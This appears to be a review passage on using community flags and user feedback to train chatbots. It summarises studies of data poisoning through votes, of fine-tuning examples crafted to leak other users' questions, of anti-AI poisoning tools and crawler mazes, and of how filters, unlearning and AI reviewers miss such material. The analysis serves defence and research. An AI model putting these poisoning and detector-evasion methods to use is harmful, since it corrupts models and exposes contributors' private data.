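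The box made the largest difference, raising participants' average rating of how fully they could express their objection from 4.94 to 5.67 on a scale from 1 to 7. It also made flagging feel slightly more demanding (3.86 instead of 3.66), but had no detectable effect on whether people expected to use the form again. Displaying the rules made the process seem more transparent. Whether a person or a program would review the flag made no significant difference.

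These results offer some support for letting a chatbot's users complain in their own words, as Safebot does. However, the researchers supplied posts that clearly broke the rules and told everyone to flag one, so the experiment could not show whether a text box makes flags more accurate or leads people who normally ignore bad content to report it.

In their written suggestions, 284 participants asked to hear the outcome of their flag and the reasons for it. Another 46 wanted a platform to hide or remove a post as soon as somebody flagged it, and 20 wanted more protection against people who abuse flags. The last two requests are hard to satisfy together, because immediate removal protects readers from bad posts but also lets false flaggers take down good ones, at least until somebody reviews the decision.

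### When flags become training data

Some of these findings probably apply to teachable systems with little change. People will flag without pay, a few will do far more of it than the rest, and some will flag because a friend asked them to. The speed of flagging on Yahoo Answers is much less likely to carry over. Twenty people might read a post there within ten minutes, but Karl's insult would take about two weeks to reach twenty of the library chatbot's visitors.

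Readers of a website can also compare answers. On Yahoo Answers, a false answer often appeared beside several correct ones, so even a reader who did not know the subject could see that it differed from the others. A chatbot usually gives only one answer. Its users can still recognise an insult, but, like listeners to Alexa Answers, they have less chance of noticing a falsehood.

Yahoo's staff also reviewed flags before deleting content, so a false flag usually achieved nothing and people had little reason to submit one. If flags deleted content automatically, attackers would have more to gain, and flags might become less accurate than those Kayes and colleagues studied. The same could happen if flags were used to train a filter, because a successful false flag would then affect future posts as well as the one it removed.

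Some moderators have anticipated this problem. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops with 18 people in December 2021 and January 2022. Five of them moderated communities on Reddit, Discord or Twitch and had 26 years of experience between them. The researchers asked participants to imagine a phone keyboard that warns people before they send a toxic message.

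One moderator proposed letting communities see what the filter had marked as hateful and correct its mistakes, which she thought would help it learn how each community talks. She also pointed out that bad actors could submit false corrections, and that whole communities might mark everything they agreed with as "not hateful". Unlike false flagging, this attack trains the filter to accept abuse, as the gaslight trolls in SafetyMix do.

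Her warning is an informed guess about an imaginary product. But moderators of such communities know how their members behave, and the attack she predicts needs no technical skill, because attackers would only have to press the button that the operator had given them.

Warner and colleagues suggest giving each community its own filter, so that a group's false corrections affect only that group. A support group for victims of abuse could then discuss violence without constant warnings. They acknowledge that a racist community could also train its filter to accept racist content. An operator could limit this by letting communities make a shared filter stricter but not more lenient, though the support group would then lose the exception it needs.

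The moderators also worried about showing users the software's toxicity scores for their messages. One expected users to compete over "Who can be the most hateful with a percentage score?" Safebot gives no score, but it shows a warning when it refuses a lesson, so a malicious teacher knows to try another wording. An operator could instead accept the lesson politely and never use it. Honest teachers whose lessons were wrongly discarded would then have no way to know, so they wouldn't complain.

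## Poisoned contributions that flaggers may never notice

Users of Yahoo Answers could see a bad post, recognise what was wrong with it and point to it. Large language models make each of these steps harder. What a model learns in training is not stored in any single record, and some harmful contributions would look fine to a careful reader. Researchers have measured several such attacks since 2025. Their experiments included no other users who could have flagged the results, so the implications for community flagging can only be inferred.

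### Removing a lesson that a model has absorbed

Safebot can look up who taught a reply. Some assistants built on language models can also be checked for the source of an answer, because they search a collection of texts before they answer, and an operator can delete a text from that collection. For such assistants, *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGOrigin, a tracing tool that starts from a user's report of a wrong answer. The tool takes the stored texts closest to the question, in small batches, and has the model answer from each batch alone. It stops when enough batches have led to a different answer, which narrows millions of texts to a short list. It then scores each listed text by how well it matches the question and how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and separates the suspicious texts from the rest.

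RAGOrigin identified the poisoned texts accurately in tests with 15 kinds of attack and up to 16.7 million texts. The study assumed that users notice wrong answers and report them honestly.

Retraining a model without the bad examples is expensive and requires knowing which ones they are. "Machine unlearning" methods try to cancel the effect of chosen examples more cheaply. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, concluded that these methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining. The methods failed even though the researchers had specified which examples were poisoned. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) explains that poisoned examples teach a model a behaviour, which can persist even if the model no longer reproduces the examples.

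Flags would identify only some of the bad examples, and removing those may not be enough. In experiments for *Corrective Machine Unlearning* with 1% of the training data manipulated, retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the harm. (One unlearning method did remove the effect of one kind of attack when the researchers knew only a tenth of the manipulated examples.) BlenderBot 3's users flagged at most about 5% of its inappropriate replies, so an operator that relied on flags alone might find far fewer than 80% of the bad examples.

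A single flag could be more useful if it led to the other poisoned examples. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes a method that starts from an input the model gets wrong because of poisoning and finds the training examples responsible. Retraining without them removed the effects of three attacks, all on image models.

### How far one person's votes can change a model

Hillel and colleagues, whose attacker taught a model only by voting on its answers, mixed 200 of these votes with 1,800 pieces of ordinary feedback from a public dataset in their main tests. The model had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table gives the share of the trained model's answers that contained what the attacker had voted for:

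| What the votes promoted | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| An imaginary animal is real | 51% to 65% (5% before) | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | No lasting effect |
| Program code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

A model picking at random between two answers would choose the false one half the time, so the 51% result means that the model had lost its preference for the truth without gaining a firm preference for the falsehood. When the model had to write its own answers, the false facts disappeared, and even with 5,000 of 10,000 examples poisoned, they showed up in only 16% of answers. The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in ordinary programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can strengthen something a model already does more easily than they can teach it a new fact.

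The attack worked with a small share of the votes. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The researchers think that ordinary votes, which concern other subjects, do little to cancel votes that all push in one direction. One person could cast 100 votes in an afternoon. A popular chatbot collects far more than 10,000 ordinary votes, though, and the experiment did not test that many.

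Theory does not settle how many votes an attacker needs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds examples may need many of them. It also cites an attack that reverses only a few existing judgments, which is enough because the attacker chooses which ones. Ordinary users can add votes but cannot reverse other people's, so the proof is closer to their situation.

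The training method also seems to matter. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the imaginary-animal test with another common method, the effect was about 11% on two-way choices and 5% on free answers. This is much weaker than their main result, though they call the two comparable.

The experiment tested no defence and gave nobody a way to flag content, but the poisoned content gives some idea of what users would have noticed. Code that skips a security check runs normally, so a person who asked for a working program would have no reason to complain. Someone who asks for financial news usually doesn't know it already, so they would be unlikely to notice an error. In both cases, the people best placed to spot the fault are experts who could have answered the question themselves.

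The votes may be easier to spot than their results. Hundreds of approving votes from one account for the same claim are unusual, and a per-user check like those in SafetyMix might catch them. Only the operator could make this check, because other users can't see how someone voted in a private conversation. The operator would also have to find nearly all the votes. If an attacker cast 500 votes through several accounts and the operator found 80% of them, the remaining 100 would be as many as the attack on financial news needed to have a measurable effect.

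### Poisoned examples with nothing wrong in them

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied contributions that contain no falsehood or insult, unlike votes for a falsehood, which leave a false sentence in the data. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which some developers collect from the public. The attacker wanted to make the finished model reveal questions that other contributors had supplied.

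Some of this leakage happens without an attack. After normal fine-tuning, one model reproduced 2.38% of the other contributors' questions (roughly 120) almost word for word. When the attacker added 50 examples to about 5,000 honest ones, the model reproduced 8.84% (445). The effect varied widely across the four models and two datasets, and in the weakest case 100 poisoned examples raised leakage only from 1.19% to 1.28%. The questions came from public collections of maths and programming problems, so no real person's secrets leaked. If a company fine-tuned a model on customers' questions, the leaks could include private information.

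The attacker in these tests wrote both the questions and the answers. Furukawa and Oprea also tested a weaker attacker, who could only talk to a chatbot whose conversations the developer later used for training. This attacker had less success, raising leakage to 3.49% in the model that had leaked 2.38% without an attack, compared with 8.44% when the first attacker submitted the same number of complete examples.

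The researchers then tried to find 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 honest ones, using three programs that look for unusual text. They ran each program on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together. Five of these nine configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best found 39%, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

A language model also checked each example for relevance, safety and respect for privacy, among other things. It flagged about 4% of the poisoned examples. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, compared with the 1.9% expected from picking examples at random.

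Human reviewers took no part in this test, but they would probably have struggled too. Each poisoned example looked like ordinary material on the right subject, and the harm came from the effect of many such examples on the model. Waiting for users to flag the output would not help either, because only the attacker who asked for a leaked question sees it, and the contributor whose question was leaked may never find out.

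### When a community supplies the bad data

Community-based detection depends on a community that wants the system to learn well, and some communities want it to learn badly. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities that support, oppose or discuss AI, and examined what three anti-AI tools produce. People who use such tools often object to companies training models on their work without consent. They don't offer their material as a contribution, but a developer who collects it will still train on it.

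One of the tools, Poison Fountain, generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners can send this material to crawlers, the programs that gather web pages for training data. The other two, Nepenthes and Iocaine, trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. These sites single out crawlers to receive the material, so ordinary visitors have little chance to see and flag it.

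Three researchers checked 322 of Poison Fountain's documents by hand. They found invented facts, broken logic or misused programming functions in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. Even so, 93.6% of the code passed a set of public filters for training data, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. The filters check the code's form, not whether it is correct. The comparison assumes that somebody uploads the code to a public repository, because the filters were designed for code from such repositories.

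Some of the tools' output has already reached Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to build training datasets. In the first half of 2026, the archive stored 564 different documents from three sources that Reddit users had disclosed. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and the rest were pages from mazes. The researchers also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a published training dataset, and found one page from Nepenthes.

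These amounts are tiny, and the researchers did not train a model to test whether the amounts matter. They cite earlier work in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters. But that kind of attack repeatedly teaches the same behaviour, whereas Poison Fountain's errors vary between documents and may not change a model's behaviour in any consistent way.

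Poisoning is also a minority activity among AI's opponents. Of 3,312 posts that discussed or proposed action against AI, 4.6% were about data poisoning. Many more posts were about tools that alter images to make them less useful for training. In Poison Fountain's own forum, the developer wrote more than half of the posts. A few very active people can evidently sustain an attack on training data, just as a few people do much of the flagging on other platforms.

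Both sides of the dispute also discussed using moderation tools against each other. Some supporters of AI proposed reporting opponents to Reddit's administrators or voting together, and some opponents described reporting AI-generated images as spam. The researchers found only about ten posts with concrete proposals like these, so they are evidence of a motive for false flagging but don't show how common it is.

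Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers use what communities disclose about these tools to decide which websites to exclude. This is the closest the study comes to community detection, but the researchers did not test it as a defence. They point out that all three sources had appeared in community posts, but this was inevitable because they had used those posts to find the sources. Two websites run by Iocaine's developer, which no post in the study had disclosed, supplied another 4,353 documents, or 88.5% of all the tool output they found in the archive. A developer who had relied on the disclosures would have missed those documents.

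### What developers would lose without user feedback

Developers could avoid poisoned votes by not training on votes. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that one popular training method scores a model's answers by fixed rules instead of outside judgments, so malicious voters cannot influence the scores. Fixed rules work for checking a sum or testing a program, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a reply is rude, misleading or irrelevant.

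Users also notice faults that models miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 real cases in which a user had complained about a chatbot's answer. They asked other models to improve each answer, with and without the complaint. A large model dealt with the problem in 89% of cases when it had the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

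These percentages are uncertain because a language model judged whether each new answer had dealt with the complaint, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a person's. They agreed much better in a second test, where the researchers had planted the errors and knew what a correct answer required. In that test, feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%.

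Feedback that indicated only that something was wrong, which is all a flag button conveys, still helped somewhat. In a smaller test with planted errors, it raised the small model's success rate from 49% to 60%, while feedback that explained how to fix the error raised it to 81%. The large model gained about three percentage points from the warning alone.

None of the feedback was deliberately false, and the method could not have exposed a malicious user. In the real conversations, an answer counted as fixed if it did what the user had asked. If a user had replaced a library's true opening hours with false ones, an answer that repeated the false hours would have counted as fixed. The researchers had also removed complaints that reflected only one person's wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. This removed slightly more than half of the feedback.

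*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* gives a less favourable view of feedback. Users' praise tended to follow requests that were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some people praised a chatbot for not refusing them. When the researchers trained models on answers rewritten to address complaints, the results depended on the test. Compared with answers written without the complaints, this training raised one model's score from 6.38 to 6.86 on short questions but lowered it from 28.0 to 23.4 on longer, harder ones, which were scored on a different scale.

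Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier studies undervalued feedback because they relied on AI judges that could not recognise the improvements. This could explain why a judge in the 2025 study usually preferred answers written without the complaint. It may explain the training results too, since a language model also scored those tests. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues only had models revise answers, not train on the feedback, so the disagreement about training remains open.

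### Can AI reviewers replace the flaggers?

Unlike volunteers, an AI reviewer can read every contribution before training, including private conversations that no other user sees, and it doesn't get bored or hold a grudge. For visible abuse, it can also be about as reliable as a person. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The best of eight models agreed with the final human verdicts on which Reddit posts were toxic at 0.72, while pairs of trained people agreed with each other at 0.60 to 0.83.

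The same study found AI reviewers much worse than human checkers at finding Poison Fountain's hidden errors. Six models given the same instructions as the humans had agreement scores with them of only 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the humans. But the human checkers were researchers who examined each document for errors, and an ordinary user who glances at an answer would catch fewer. The result therefore doesn't establish that volunteer flaggers would do better than AI reviewers.

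Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a strong model often fails to choose the answer that fixes a user's problem. They selected real cases in which only the answer written with the user's complaint had fixed the problem, then asked the model which of the two answers was better. It chose the fixed one in 34% of cases when the large model had written the answers and 54% when the small one had. The judge could also declare a tie, so it did not necessarily prefer the faulty answer in the other cases. These failures seem to occur partly because judges reward better style and overlook errors of substance.

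Models were also worse at judging problems that they could not solve. In the tests with planted errors, the large model picked the correct answer 88% of the time if it could fix the error without help, and 72% if it could fix it only with feedback. An AI reviewer is therefore likely to miss some of the same errors as the model it checks, especially if the two are similar. A stronger reviewer helps. On errors that the small model could not fix alone, the strong judge was right 81% of the time, compared with 68% for the small model. But a company that releases its best model may have no stronger one to check it.

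AI reviewers could instead work from users' complaints. People already complain in ordinary words far more often than they press buttons. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that more than half of users' later messages in the long conversations it examined contained feedback, mostly negative. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, detected only 36% of this feedback when it read whole conversations, though newer models may do better.

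Seeing the user's complaint also changed an AI judge's verdict. The judge in that study preferred the answer written with the complaint 19% of the time when it saw only the original question, and 48% of the time when it also saw the complaint. An honest complaint can thus direct a reviewer to a fault it would have missed, but a false one might sway it just as easily.
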